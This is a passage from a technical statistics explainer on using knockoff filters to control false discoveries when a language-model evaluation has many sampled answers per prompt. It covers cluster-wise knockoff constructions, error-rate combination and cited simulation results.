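The argument is weaker for other models. Suppose a negation in the prompt helps at high temperatures and hurts equally at low ones. The negation's effect averages out in the prompt-level table, and the effect of temperature averages out in the sample-level table, so both tests would miss a pattern that a random forest could find in the full table.

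### When the two parts behave differently

Splitting a predictor is often useful even without knockoffs, because its prompt-level mean and the samples' deviations from that mean can have different relationships with the outcome. A regression on the unsplit column blends those relationships into one coefficient.

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked four language models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, changed one word in the model's written reasoning, and measured how far the probability of its original answer fell. On questions that mainly required knowledge, models depended more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident (r = −0.97 across the eight language averages). Within a language, confidence was essentially unrelated to this dependence (r = −0.01). A language's mean confidence would therefore look like a strong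 predictor, and deviations from that mean would look like a null one.

The first correlation is based on only eight languages, however many answers go into each average. Resck and colleagues accounted for this when they tested their main language-level predictor, the amount of text available in each language. They compared the observed slope with the slopes from all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight values to the languages. The knockoff filter would not be useful on a table this small. The fixed-X construction needs at least twice as many rows as predictors, so eight rows allow at most four predictors, and at q = 0.2 the filter selects either none or at least five.

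Answer length raises a similar question. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and found that wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems averaged over 6,000 tokens (word fragments), while correct ones averaged under 3,000. Hard questions may require longer answers, or longer answers may introduce errors. The deviations help separate these explanations because they compare answers to the same question.

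Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared reasoning traces within each question, using 16 traces per question from ten models. They subtracted each question's mean from both the length and the correctness of its traces, then correlated what remained. They left out questions that a model always or never got right, because correctness doesn't vary on those questions. For most models, shorter traces were more often correct.

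### The per-family error rate

Bacci and colleagues tested their method with the per-family error rate as its target instead of the false discovery rate. The per-family error rate is the expected number of null predictors selected, E[V], while the false discovery rate is their expected share of all selections. A per-family error rate of 1 means one false selection on average, which is a small problem in a list of 30 but a serious one in a list of two.

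Janson and Su (2015), in *Familywise Error Rate Control via Knockoffs*, showed how to control the per-family error rate. The analyst goes through the W scores in decreasing order of absolute value, selects each predictor with a positive score, and stops at the v-th negative score. With valid knockoffs, the null signs behave like fair coin tosses, and the number of heads before the v-th tail averages v, so the per-family error rate is at most v. This rule has no minimum list size, so it can select a single predictor.

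The simulation compared two ways of making and using knockoffs:

- **Sequential knockoffs** come from Kormaksson, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential knockoffs for continuous and categorical predictors*. The analyst follows the one-at-a-time method of Candès and colleagues and estimates each distribution with a regression. Bacci and colleagues used a later, faster version.
- **Derandomized knockoffs** come from Ren, Wei and Candès (2020), in *Derandomizing Knockoffs*. The analyst repeats the whole procedure with new knockoffs, here 31 times, and keeps the predictors selected in at least half of the runs.

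Both methods assume independent rows.

### What the simulation found

Bacci and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 300 people measured five times. The 60 predictors were 20 columns of deviations from each person's mean, the 20 columns of those means, and 20 other columns that were constant for each person. Twelve predictors were real: four deviations and eight that were constant for each person. The random part of the outcome had an intraclass correlation of 0.8.

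| Test | Knockoffs | Target number of false selections | Actual number | False discovery rate | Share of real predictors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 together | Sequential | 2 | 9.74 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| All 60 together | Derandomized | 2 | 18.18 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Separate | Sequential | 1 + 1 | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Separate | Derandomized | 1 + 1 | 3.24 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

Testing prompt-level and sample-level predictors separately removed most of the false selections with either method. When all the predictors were tested together, the derandomized version selected 18 null predictors on average and missed more than half of the real ones. The false discovery rates in the table are observed rates, not targets, so 0.22 does not by itself mean that a method failed.

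The derandomized version exceeded the targets Bacci and colleagues set for false selections in the test of cluster-level predictors, averaging 2.08 against a target of 1 and 3.67 against a target of 2. With 100 datasets, the standard error would be about 0.14 if the count varied as Janson and Su's theory implies, so the excess over the target of 1 is too large to be chance. In the test of deviations, the derandomized version averaged 1.16 against a target of 1, which could be chance. Sequential knockoffs stayed below the target in both tests.

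The rule for combining runs may be part of the explanation. Ren and colleagues prove that keeping predictors selected in at least half of the runs gives at most twice the nominal error rate. This bound drops to the nominal rate under an extra condition on how often null predictors are selected, and they had never seen a case that needed the factor of two. The knockoffs may also have been poor copies, because the method had to learn the joint distribution of 40 predictors from 300 rows. Eight of the 40 were binary, but Bacci and colleagues got similar results when all the predictors were continuous.

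Separate testing also helped the elastic net, a relative of the lasso that uses no knockoffs. With the stricter of two penalty settings, the lasso version made 15.38 false selections on the full table and 6.27 in the separate tests. Bacci and colleagues suggest this is because each level benefits from its own penalty. Cross-validation may also contribute if it splits the full table by row, since measurements of one person then end up in both the training and test data.

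### One row per prompt

The separate test works for prompt-level predictors because the rows of the second table are independent if the prompts are independent of one another. Row-wise knockoffs are then valid under the usual model-X conditions, and the original guarantee holds again. Fixed-X knockoffs also work if the linear model holds for the averages and every prompt has the same number of samples, because the errors are then independent and have equal variance.

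Averaging the outcomes for each prompt reduces 2,000 rows to 200 but loses no information about the linear effect of a prompt-level predictor. In the running example, the average of ten outcomes has variance 0.55σ², so 200 averages carry as much information as 200/0.55, or about 364, independent single outcomes. This equals the effective sample size calculated from the design effect for the full table.

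The weights in step 4 matter when clusters differ in size. Weighting by size reproduces the coefficients from the full table, but it gives large clusters too much influence when their rows are alike. At an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 samples is only 9% more informative than the average of 10, but gets ten times the weight. With model-X knockoffs, this reduces power but doesn't create false discoveries, because the weights apply equally to originals and knockoffs. With fixed-X knockoffs, it breaks the assumption of equal error variance. Cluster size also affects the predictors. For example, mean answer length is noisier for a prompt with three samples than for one with thirty, and the knockoff of that predictor must reproduce this difference.

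The tester must also average over the right clusters. For Al-Haque and Johnson's software tasks, one row per task would still leave many related rows per repository, so a test of repository features needs one row per repository, or 1,553 rows. For De Silva and colleagues' industrial maintenance questions, one row per rule would leave 118 rows, enough for at most 59 predictors with fixed-X knockoffs.

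### Why the deviations still cause trouble

The sample-level test keeps all 2,000 rows, so it does not regain the guarantee in the same way. Anyone could tell the real column from its knockoff by adding up the values for a single prompt, because the ten real deviations always sum to zero and ten row-wise knockoff values almost never do. The effect on the W scores depends on whether the tester also subtracts each prompt's mean from the outcome. The following calculation is not in the papers cited here.

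Take a null predictor whose deviations have variance 1, are unrelated to the other predictors and are equally correlated within a prompt. Since the m deviations from a prompt sum to zero, any two of them have covariance −1/(m − 1). Let rᵢ be the outcome in row i minus the overall average, and let r̄ be the average of the rᵢ in that prompt. With the outcomes held fixed, one prompt contributes

[m/(m − 1)] × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

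to the variance of the inner product between the deviations and the outcome. Whatever the samples from one prompt share, such as the prompt's difficulty, drops out. The sum averages (m − 1)(1 − ρ)σ², so the contribution averages m(1 − ρ)σ².

The row-wise knockoff has independent values, so its contribution is simply the sum of the squared outcomes it is multiplied by. There are two cases:

- **Outcome left as it is:** The knockoff contributes Σ rᵢ², which averages mσ². The ratio of the original's variance to the knockoff's is 1 − ρ.
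- **Outcome centred within prompts:** The knockoff contributes Σ (rᵢ − r̄)², and the ratio is m/(m − 1).

Bacci and colleagues leave the outcome as it is. In the running example, the ratio is then 0.5, and the Cauchy formula used earlier for prompt length gives a null deviation a positive score only 39% of the time. The knockoff can correlate with differences in difficulty between prompts, while the real deviations cannot. The extra negative scores raise the threshold, so the test is too cautious and misses real predictors.

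Centring the outcome removes those differences and makes the test slightly too lenient. The size of the bias depends on the number of samples per prompt:

| Samples per prompt | Variance ratio, centred outcome | Chance of a positive null score | Odds of a positive sign for a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 61% | 15 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 54% | 2.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 52% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 51% | 1.4 to 1 |

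The last column gives scores in standard deviations of the knockoff's inner product. With ten samples, the bias is small compared with the odds of 106 to 1 for prompt length in the full table, but with two samples it is too large to ignore. Knockoffs that also sum to zero within prompts and match the variance of the real deviations could remove it.

The published simulation supports this calculation only in part. With five rows per cluster and an intraclass correlation of 0.8, the ratio for an uncentred outcome is 0.2, and null deviations should have positive scores about 27% of the time. Sequential knockoffs made fewer false selections than the target allowed, but derandomized knockoffs did not. The calculation assumes uncorrelated predictors, while many of the simulated ones had correlations of 0.6 and all of them shared a time trend. The simulation also could not show much loss of power,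 because the real deviations had effects strong enough for both methods to find nearly all of them.

Some sample-level predictors, such as a randomly drawn temperature, do not need splitting because row-wise knockoffs already work for them. Leaving them unsplit also avoids a problem with centring binary predictors. If three of a prompt's ten samples list the correct option first, the centred values are 0.7 and −0.3, and a prompt with a different proportion has a different pair. Bacci and colleagues note that existing knockoff generators cannot handle values that change from prompt to prompt in this way.

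### Combining the two lists

Testing the two kinds of predictors separately produces two lists, each with its own error rate. The per-family error rate is the expected number of false selections, so if it is at most 1 for each list, it is at most 2 for both lists combined. False discovery rates do not combine as simply.

Suppose each list always contains six real predictors and, in half of all datasets, also contains four null ones. Each list then has a false discovery rate of ½ × 4/10, or 20%. If the null predictors appear in the two lists independently, the combined list has no null predictors in a quarter of datasets, 4 out of 16 in half, and 8 out of 20 in the remaining quarter, so its false discovery rate is 22.5%.

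With many lists, the combined false discovery rate can far exceed the target set for each list. In *Many phenotypes without many false discoveries*, Peterson, Bogomolov and colleagues (2015) simulated 3,000 genetic variants, each tested against 100 traits. Controlling the false discovery rate separately for each variant did not control it for the whole collection. With two lists, the combined rate cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates. An approximation by Yekutieli, described in Rosenblatt's *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013), suggests that the excess is usually much smaller than this bound allows. For two lists tested at 20% each, with twelve discoveries in total, it gives a combined rate of 0.2 × 14/13, or about 21.5%.

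A tester who needs to guarantee a combined false discovery rate of at most 20% could run each test at 10%, but each test would then have to select at least ten predictors or none. The tester could instead use the values defined in *Derandomized knockoffs*. Each selected predictor gets a value of p/(1 + N), where p is the number of predictors in its test and N is the number of scores in that test at or below minus the threshold. All other predictors get zero. The paper averages these values over repeated runs, but its argument also allows pooling them across the two levels. With P predictors in total, the tester finds the largest k for which the k-th highest value is at least P/(qk), and selects the top k. If the knockoffs at both levels are valid, this limits the combined false discovery rate to q, however the two tests are related.

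For example, suppose there are 60 prompt-level columns and 20 sample-level ones, and q = 0.2. If the prompt-level test selects 15 predictors with N = 1 and the sample-level test selects 8 with N = 0, each predictor gets a value of 30 in the first group and 20 in the second. The cutoff for all 23 is 80/(0.2 × 23), or about 17.4, so the tester keeps them all. If the tests select only 12 and 5 predictors with the same N, the values stay the same but the cutoffs rise. The cutoff for all 17 is about 23.5, which the sample-level predictors miss, and the cutoff for the 12 prompt-level predictors alone is about 33.3, which they miss too, so the combined list is empty.

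Testing the two lists separately may also help. In *Simultaneous inference*, Efron (2008) analysed brain scans of dyslexic and other children at 15,443 locations, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. A pooled analysis flagged 198 locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Separate analyses of the two halves flagged 281 in the front and none in the back, so pooling had missed findings in the front and added doubtful ones in the back. Efron also argues that separate analyses only slightly weaken control of the false discovery rate.

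### The running example with 200 rows

The tester's prompt-level table has 200 rows, and its outcome is the share of a prompt's ten answers that were correct. It has 40 prompt-level predictors and up to 20 means of sample-level predictors, and 200 rows are enough for fixed-X knockoffs even with all 60 columns. The means of randomly drawn settings, such as temperature, are unrelated to the prompt-level predictors, so the tester can drop them without making a null predictor look real. Mean answer length should stay because it may differ systematically between prompts.

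Suppose again that ten prompt-level predictors are real and score above every null one. At q = 0.2, the rough calculation for row-wise knockoffs on the full table gave a list of about 27 predictors, about 17 of them null. The same calculation for the 200-row table gives about 11, one or two of them null.

The sample-level table has 2,000 rows and 20 columns. The tester can centre the outcome and predictors such as answer length within prompts, and leave randomly drawn settings unchanged. Software from Novartis's research arm, NIBR, has separate functions for the false discovery rate and the per-family error rate, so the tester does not have to use the target that Bacci and colleagues chose.

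The choice matters most when one level has few real predictors. If only three sample-level predictors are real, a separate test at q = 0.2 will often select nothing because of the minimum list size. In a single valid test of all the predictors, those three could appear on the same list as the ten prompt-level ones. Setting a per-family error rate of 1 for the sample-level test would let the tester report a list of three, with a warning to expect one false selection on average if most of the 20 predictors are null.

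## Can knockoffs be built so that they respect the clusters?

Knockoffs can respect the clusters if the analyst draws them together for all the rows of a prompt instead of one row at a time. The analyst could then include all 60 predictors in the running example in a single test, with one list of selected predictors and one false discovery rate. However, the analyst must know how each predictor varies between and within prompts. A simpler alternative is to split the table into subsamples with one answer per prompt, but the filter then loses much of its power.

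### Knockoffs for whole families

The closest precedent is KnockoffGWAS, a genetics method that models the DNA of relatives jointly. It searches for genetic variants associated with a trait, using a table with one row per person and one column per variant. It assumes that different families are independent but allows any dependence within a family.

KnockoffGWAS applies the swap condition to each family as a unit. Swapping a variant with its knockoff for every member of the family at once must leave the joint distribution of the family's data unchanged. A tester needs the same condition to hold for the ten rows of each prompt.

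KnockoffGWAS models each chromosome copy as a mosaic of pieces taken from 100 other copies in the data, with occasional mutations. Relatives share long segments inherited from a common ancestor, so the model uses the same pieces for them along those segments. Their knockoffs then share segments in the same places, although the content of the segments may differ from the real DNA. An exact calculation would be too slow, because the four chromosome copies of two relatives have 100⁴, or 100 million, joint states at every position. KnockoffGWAS therefore leaves the knockoff identical to the original at the ends of each shared segment, which splits the calculation into manageable parts but slightly reduces power.

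The developers tested the method on the UK Biobank, a British health database with about 487,000 usable participants. Of these, 136,818 had close relatives in the database, in 57,164 families. Kinship between relatives looked the same whether estimated from the real variants or from the knockoffs. On simulated traits with known genetic causes, the method kept the false discovery rate below its target, even among people with very strong family ties. The developers report that ignoring relatedness in that group would have made the rate much higher than the target. On real traits, including relatives led to many more discoveries than keeping only unrelated people.

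The problem is harder for someone testing an AI. The families had 2.4 members on average, while a prompt may have ten or more answers. Biologists also understand inheritance well enough to model it, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people write prompts.

### Gaussian knockoffs for a whole prompt

If the predictors are Gaussian, a small change to the usual recipe is enough. The construction below is not in the papers cited here.

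Let X be the part of the table that belongs to one prompt, with m rows and p columns, and let every column have mean zero. Suppose that the covariance between predictor j in row a and predictor l in row b is

R_ab × Σ_jl,

where Σ describes how the predictors are related and R describes how the rows are related. For independent rows, R has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For predictors that are constant within prompts, every entry of R is 1.

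The knockoffs are

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹D) + E,

where D is again the diagonal matrix diag(s), not the design effect. The usual recipe draws the noise E separately for each row, with covariance V = 2D − DΣ⁻¹D. The cluster-wise version gives the noise the same relationship between rows as the predictors have, so the covariance between noise j in row a and noise l in row b is R_ab × V_jl.

To check that this works, take any two rows a and b. The covariance between their knockoffs is

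R_ab × [(I − DΣ⁻¹)Σ(I − Σ⁻¹D) + V] = R_ab × [Σ − 2D + DΣ⁻¹D + 2D − DΣ⁻¹D] = R_ab × Σ,

which is also the covariance between the original rows. The covariance between the originals in one row and the knockoffs in the other is R_ab × (Σ − D). It differs from R_ab × Σ only on the diagonal, where a predictor meets its own knockoff. Swapping any predictor with its knockoff therefore changes none of these covariances, and since all the columns are Gaussian, the whole joint distribution stays the same. With separate noise in each row, V would be missing from the first calculation whenever a and b differ. That is why the row-wise knockoffs of word count had a correlation of only 0.64 between two samples of one prompt.

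In that example, a prompt with a word count of 2 and a sentence count of 1 had a knockoff word count with mean 0.67 and noise of variance 0.36. The cluster-wise method draws the noise once for the prompt, so if the draw is 0.3, the knockoff word count is 0.97 in all ten rows.

For deviations from a prompt's mean, R has 1 − 1/m on the diagonal and −1/m elsewhere. The analyst gets noise with this pattern by making ten separate draws and subtracting their average from each. The knockoffs then sum to zero within each prompt, as the real deviations do, and have the right variance. This removes the bias that remained when Bacci and colleagues' method used row-wise knockoffs for the deviations.

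A predictor such as answer length has a part that all samples of a prompt share and a part that is new in each sample. Let Σ_b be the covariance of the shared parts and Σ_w the covariance of the new parts. With m samples per prompt, the prompt averages have covariance Σ_b + Σ_w/m, and in the Gaussian case they are independent of the samples' deviations from them. The analyst can therefore make knockoffs of the averages and the deviations separately and add them. Swapping answer length with its knockoff swaps both its averages and its deviations, which leaves the joint distribution of predictors and knockoffs unchanged.

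| Predictor | Noise in the ten knockoff values for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | One draw, repeated ten times |
| Deviations of answer length | Ten draws minus their average |
| Answer length, not split | One shared draw plus ten centred draws |
| Temperature, drawn afresh for each sample | Ten separate draws |

Because these knockoffs are valid for the full table, the tester can fit one model to all 120 columns. A random forest could then detect that a negation helps at high temperatures and hurts at low ones, which separate tests would miss. The real length column also no longer has an advantage from identifying prompts, because its knockoff identifies them just as well.

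The recipe uses only the dependence among the predictors, not the intraclass correlation of the outcome. The tester must still know which rows belong to the same cluster. If the 200 prompts came from 20 templates, their features would be related within templates, and each template would be a cluster.

### When the covariances are unknown

In practice, the tester has to estimate Σ_b and Σ_w. The prompt averages of the 60 predictors have 1,830 variances and covariances, and there are only 200 prompts to estimate them from. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Testing Multivariate Conditional Independence Using Exchangeable Sampling and Sufficient Statistics* that estimating such parameters can inflate the error rate of a related test.

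An exact solution exists when the predictors are Gaussian and the rows are independent. Huang and Janson (2019), in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning*, hold the table's observed means and covariance matrix fixed. The table's distribution then no longer depends on the true means and covariance matrix, so the analyst can draw valid knockoffs without knowing them. The formula closely resembles the one for fixed-X knockoffs, except that the extra columns Ũ must point in random directions. The method also needs more than twice as many rows as predictors.

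The method extends to clusters if every prompt has the same number of samples, although Huang and Janson do not discuss this case. The 200 prompt averages are independent rows, more than twice the number of predictors (60). The ten deviations from each prompt's average are not independent, but a rotation turns them into nine independent values per predictor, giving 1,800 rows for the 20 sample-level predictors. The analyst makes knockoffs of the averages and of the rotated deviations, rotates the latter back and adds the two parts. If the predictors are Gaussian, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q without estimating their covariance.

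This exactness reduces power only slightly unless the number of rows is close to the minimum. Huang and Janson simulated 1,000 predictors and found nearly the same power as with a known distribution, except at about 2.5 rows per predictor or fewer. The tester has 3.3 prompts per predictor. Extra prompts with unscored answers can also help. The tester makes knockoffs for all the prompts, then keeps only those for the scored ones. This could be useful when human grading is the expensive step.

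Some evaluation datasets fall below the minimum. Motger and colleagues' 9,000 prompts had 124 linguistic features but came from only 100 pairs of definitions, and a test of differences between pairs would need more than 248 pairs. Comparing the 90 variants within each pair would give up to 8,900 rows, so it might still be feasible to test how rewording a given definition changes performance.

### Knockoffs that are valid but useless

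Any permitted s gives valid knockoffs, but the choice of s can determine whether the filter finds anything. Spector and Janson (2020) show in *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* that the usual advice, to make each predictor as weakly correlated with its knockoff as possible, can fail badly when predictors are correlated.

The word-count example is such a case. With a correlation of 0.8 and the largest permitted s, 0.4, word count plus its knockoff always equals sentence count plus its knockoff. Suppose more words lower accuracy and more sentences raise it by the same amount. Accuracy then depends on the difference between the two counts, and the difference between their knockoffs is the same with the sign reversed. A regression can therefore explain the results equally well with the originals or the knockoffs, so the real predictors may get negative W scores.

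Spector and Janson prove that when all pairs of predictors have the same correlation, and it is at least 0.5, the power of almost every importance measure can fall to zero as the table grows. They recommend choosing s so that each predictor is as hard as possible to reconstruct from the other columns. In their simulations, this often gave much more power than the usual choice and never gave much less. Text features are often strongly correlated, so a tester should choose s this way for both the averages and the deviations.

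### Subsamples and e-values

The other construction avoids modelling the dependence between rows. Chi and colleagues developed it for time series in which nearby months are similar but distant ones are almost independent. It splits the data into subsamples so that neighbouring months fall in different ones. With three subsamples, the first contains months 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starts at month 2, and the third at month 3. The analyst runs the filter on each subsample with row-wise knockoffs and combines the results using e-values.

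An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Derandomized knockoffs* assigns p/(1 + N) to each selected predictor and 0 to the others. These values, which were used to combine two lists, are e-values in a slightly looser sense. Their sum over all the null predictors is at most p on average, but the value for a single null predictor may average more than 1.

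The analyst averages each predictor's e-values over the subsamples to get e_j and applies the same selection rule as for the two lists. If it selects R predictors, each has an average of at least p/(qR), so 1/R ≤ q × e_j/p. Adding this up over the null predictors on the list gives

false discovery proportion ≤ (q/p) × (sum of e_j over all null predictors).

In each subsample, the sum over null predictors equals p × V⁺/(1 + N), where N counts every W score at or below minus the threshold. N includes any such scores from real predictors, so it is at least V⁻, and the sum is at most p × V⁺/(1 + V⁻). V⁺/(1 + V⁻) averages at most 1 by the coin-flip argument, so the right-hand side is at most q on average. This holds even though the subsamples share prompts or neighbouring months, because averages add up in the same way whether or not the subsamples are related.

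If the final list is not empty, it includes every predictor that the filter selected in all the subsamples and leaves out any that it selected in none of them. The filter's level within each subsample, q₁, can differ from the target q for the final list, but the analyst has to fix both in advance.

Chi and colleagues tested the method on simulated series with 270 candidate predictors, 17 of which affected the average outcome. The target false discovery rate was 20%, and q₁ was 20% divided by the number of subsamples. These are the results for a linear model with strong dependence on past outcomes:

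| Months | Subsamples | False discovery rate, lasso | Real predictors found, lasso | False discovery rate, random forest | Real predictors found, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 23.7% | 99.2% | 27.3% | 39.1% |
| 200 | 2 | 10.8% | 52.9% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 200 | 3 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 1 | 18.8% | 100% | 20.8% | 72.9% |
| 500 | 2 | 14.2% | 99.9% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| 500 | 3 | 12.1% | 99.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

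With one subsample, which ignores the dependence, the false discovery rate exceeded the target in the shorter series. Part of the excess may come from the knockoffs, which used an estimated covariance matrix. The dependence was milder than in most evaluation data, since the 50 external series had a correlation of only 0.2 between successive months. Splitting the data kept the rate below the target, but with 200 months it removed most of the power.

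### One answer per prompt in each subsample

For clustered evaluations, the first subsample can contain the first answer to every prompt, the second can contain the second answer, and so on. The running example then has ten subsamples of 200 rows each.

This method suits clusters better than time series in one respect. Distant months are never completely independent, so Chi and colleagues add a term to their bound for the remaining dependence and prove control only as the series grows. Answers to unrelated prompts are independent, so that term is zero. If the tester knows the distribution of the predictors in a single row, the guarantee is exact for any number of prompts. The guarantee uses the single-row definition of a null predictor, so a temperature setting that helps on half of all prompts and hurts equally on the other half counts as null, and its knockoff is valid.

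However, the loss of power is severe. With ten subsamples, dividing the target by the number of subsamples gives q₁ = 0.02, so each run must select at least 50 predictors or none. Only ten of the table's 60 predictors are real, so the final list would nearly always be empty.

A higher q₁ helps. Suppose that q₁ is 0.1 and a run finds all ten real predictors, with no null predictors and no large negative scores. Each real predictor then gets an e-value of 60. The cutoff for a final list of ten is 60/(0.2 × 10) = 30, so the same result in five of the ten subsamples would be enough.

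But each run uses much less evidence than the full table contains. If a prompt-level predictor's estimated effect is 3 standard errors from zero in the table of prompt averages, it would typically be only 2.2 standard errors from zero in a subsample, because one answer is noisier than the average of ten. For a randomly drawn temperature, an effect of 5 standard errors in the full table shrinks to 1.6 or less. Averaging the e-values does not restore this evidence, since a predictor that narrowly misses the threshold in every subsample gets an e-value of zero each time. For prompt-level predictors, using one row per prompt is the better choice. Subsampling makes more sense when the tester has thousands of prompts, few answers to each and many real predictors.

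### Text features are rarely Gaussian

Both constructions require knowing the distribution of the predictors, either for a whole prompt or for a single row. *Multiple testing* (2026) calls this "a big assumption", though one that may hold approximately when the analyst has plenty of unlabelled data. The features of a prompt typically include counts, yes-or-no indicators, topic labels and perhaps a clarity score from 1 to 5 assigned by another language model, and no standard distribution describes that combination.

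Sequential knockoffs can handle both continuous and categorical predictors. Kormaksson and colleagues regress each predictor on all the others and on the knockoffs already made. For a continuous predictor, they draw the knockoff from a Gaussian distribution centered on the fitted value. For a categorical one, they fit a logistic model and draw a category from the fitted probabilities, so the knockoff of a topic label is also a topic label.

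Kormaksson and colleagues simulated 2,000 rows and 200 predictors, half of them binary, and the false discovery rate stayed close to or below its 20% target. The theoretical bound of Barber and colleagues gave no useful limit in these simulations, so the evidence that the method works is empirical. The method found fewer real predictors as correlations between predictors grew. If two predictors are perfectly correlated, the regressions used to build their knockoffs fit perfectly, and the knockoffs reproduce the originals. Before analysing clinical data on 1,679 patients and 58 variables, they therefore kept only one variable from each highly correlated pair, such as weight and body mass index. A tester with both word count and character count could likewise keep only one.

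Sequential knockoffs assume independent rows, so for prompt-level features the tester should draw them from a table with one row per prompt, then copy each value to the prompt's other rows. With 60 columns, the last regression has 118 predictors and only 200 rows. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) notes that every category must occur often enough and that the order of the predictors may matter in small samples. A topic with four prompts would not occur often enough. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) reports wider doubts about whether estimated knockoffs control the error rate in finite samples.

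Another approach is to use Gaussian knockoffs anyway. In *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, knockoffs that match only the means and covariances control the false discovery rate in large samples for some importance measures. These include simple correlations and differences between regression coefficients, which depend only on means and covariances. In tests on samples of 200 rows from HIV mutation data, where every predictor is categorical, the false discovery rate was near or below the 20% target in almost all cases.

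This result is encouraging for a table of 200 prompts, but it does not cover random forests. The Gaussian knockoff of a negation indicator could be 0.37, while the real column contains only zeros and ones. Forests tend to favour columns with many possible split points, so they could score the knockoff differently from the real column for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Fan and colleagues suspect that when an importance measure depends on more than means and covariances, the knockoffs also need to match the real columns in more than means and covariances.

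*Novel Knockoff Generation and Importance Measures with Heterogeneous Data via Conditional Residuals* (2025) describes a third method, which predicts each variable from the others and makes knockoffs of the prediction errors. The paper also extends the method to categorical variables. The proof assumes that the predictions are unbiased, which is hard to verify with 200 prompts.

Binary features of answers are even harder. Suppose a column records whether each answer contains computer code, and for most prompts either all ten answers contain code or none do. The knockoff has to reproduce this pattern. The tester could model how many of a prompt's ten answers contain code, draw a new number from that model, and mark that many answers at random as containing code. But this works only if, within a prompt, the answers with code do not differ from the others in any other recorded feature. If they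 are longer, for example, the tester needs a joint model of code and length with an effect shared by all ten answers, which none of the methods above provides.

### Features that the experimenter sets at random

As with temperature, a tester who assigns features at random can make knockoffs by running the assignment procedure again, without estimating any distribution. The details must match the original design:

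- **A separate coin flip for each sample**, such as whether to include a hint, needs a new flip for each sample.
- **One coin flip for each prompt**, such as whether to add an irrelevant sentence, needs one new flip per prompt, copied to all ten rows.
- **A balanced design**, in which exactly five of the ten samples list the correct option first, needs a new random order of the same ten values. Independent flips would not always give five.

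If the tester assigns the features independently of one another, each knockoff can also be independent of its original, which makes the two easy to tell apart when the feature matters.

Most tables will also contain features that nobody assigned, such as topic and prompt length. The tester can include these in the model without giving them knockoffs or testing them, as KnockoffGWAS does with age and sex. The knockoffs must then be exchangeable with the originals given these columns, and random assignment ensures that they are. The false discovery rate covers only the assigned features, but the tester doesn't have to model the text.

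The predictor has to be the variable the tester randomised. If a tester randomly chooses which prompts a model is asked to shorten, the instruction has a known distribution but the resulting length does not, so rerunning the random number generator gives a valid knockoff only of the instruction. Such instructions don't always work. In Motger and colleagues' study, the paraphrasing model often failed to move a linguistic metric in the intended direction.

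## Can the filter start from a regression that already allows for clusters?

Fixed-X knockoffs can start from a regression's estimated coefficients and their covariance matrix. Standard methods adjust this matrix for clusters, so the tester does not have to model how 60 text features vary between and within prompts. But 200 prompts are too few to estimate the matrix well for 60 predictors, and the filter loses most of its power when many estimated coefficients share a source of error.

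### Knockoffs as added noise

The idea comes from Li and Fithian (2021), in *Whiteout*, who proved that the fixed-X filter is equivalent to adding noise to the estimated coefficients until they are uncorrelated, and then testing their signs. Let β̂ be the column of estimated coefficients, and suppose it is Gaussian with mean β, the true coefficients, and covariance matrix Λ. The procedure has three stages:

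1. Whitening. Choose a diagonal matrix Δ for which Δ − Λ has no negative eigenvalues. Draw Gaussian noise ω with mean zero and covariance Δ − Λ, and compute β̃ = β̂ + ω. The covariance of β̃ is Λ + (Δ − Λ) = Δ, so the noisy coefficients are independent of one another.
2. Ordering. Compute ξ = Λ⁻¹β̂ − Δ⁻¹β̃, which holds the information that β̃ has lost. Its covariance with β̃ is I − I = 0, so the two are independent. Using ξ and the sizes of the entries of β̃, but not their signs, rank the predictors from most to least promising and guess the sign of each coefficient.
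3. Testing signs. Look at the signs of β̃. A correct guess counts as a positive W score and a wrong one as a negative score. Apply the knockoff+ threshold to the ranked list.

Given everything the analyst saw in the second stage, the log odds that β̃_j is positive are 2|β̃_j|β_j/Δ_j, where Δ_j is the j-th diagonal entry of Δ. If β_j is zero, β̃_j is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives the independent random signs that the filter's proof requires.

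The second stage has no other rules. The analyst can try several models, plot the data or ask colleagues which features they expect to matter. Because the analyst guesses a direction for each predictor, the procedure also limits the expected share of selected predictors reported with the wrong direction.

In the usual version of the filter, the noise comes from the knockoff columns. The noisy coefficient β̃_j is the inner product of X_j − X̃_j with the outcome, divided by s_j, and its variance is 2σ²/s_j. For example, if word count and sentence count have a correlation of 0.8, with s = 0.4 and σ² = 1, their estimated coefficients each have variance 2.78 and a covariance of −2.22, because a higher coefficient on one predictor can offset a lower coefficient on the other. Whitening adds the same random number, with variance 2.22, to both coefficients, which cancels the covariance and raises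 each variance to 5.

### Using a cluster-robust covariance matrix

The three stages use only β̂ and Λ, so the coefficients do not have to come from a linear regression with independent errors. Li and Fithian prove that, as the sample grows, the false discovery rate approaches the value it would have if the estimates were exactly normal and their covariance matrix were known. This result applies to any estimate that is approximately normal in large samples, provided that its covariance matrix is invertible, the analyst has a consistent estimate of that matrix, and the choice of Δ and the scores vary continuously with the data. The theorem assumes that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the sample grows.

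Starting from the fitted coefficients is especially helpful for right-or-wrong outcomes. The covariance matrix of logistic regression coefficients depends on weights that the analyst knows only after fitting the model, so it is unclear how to design knockoff columns in advance.

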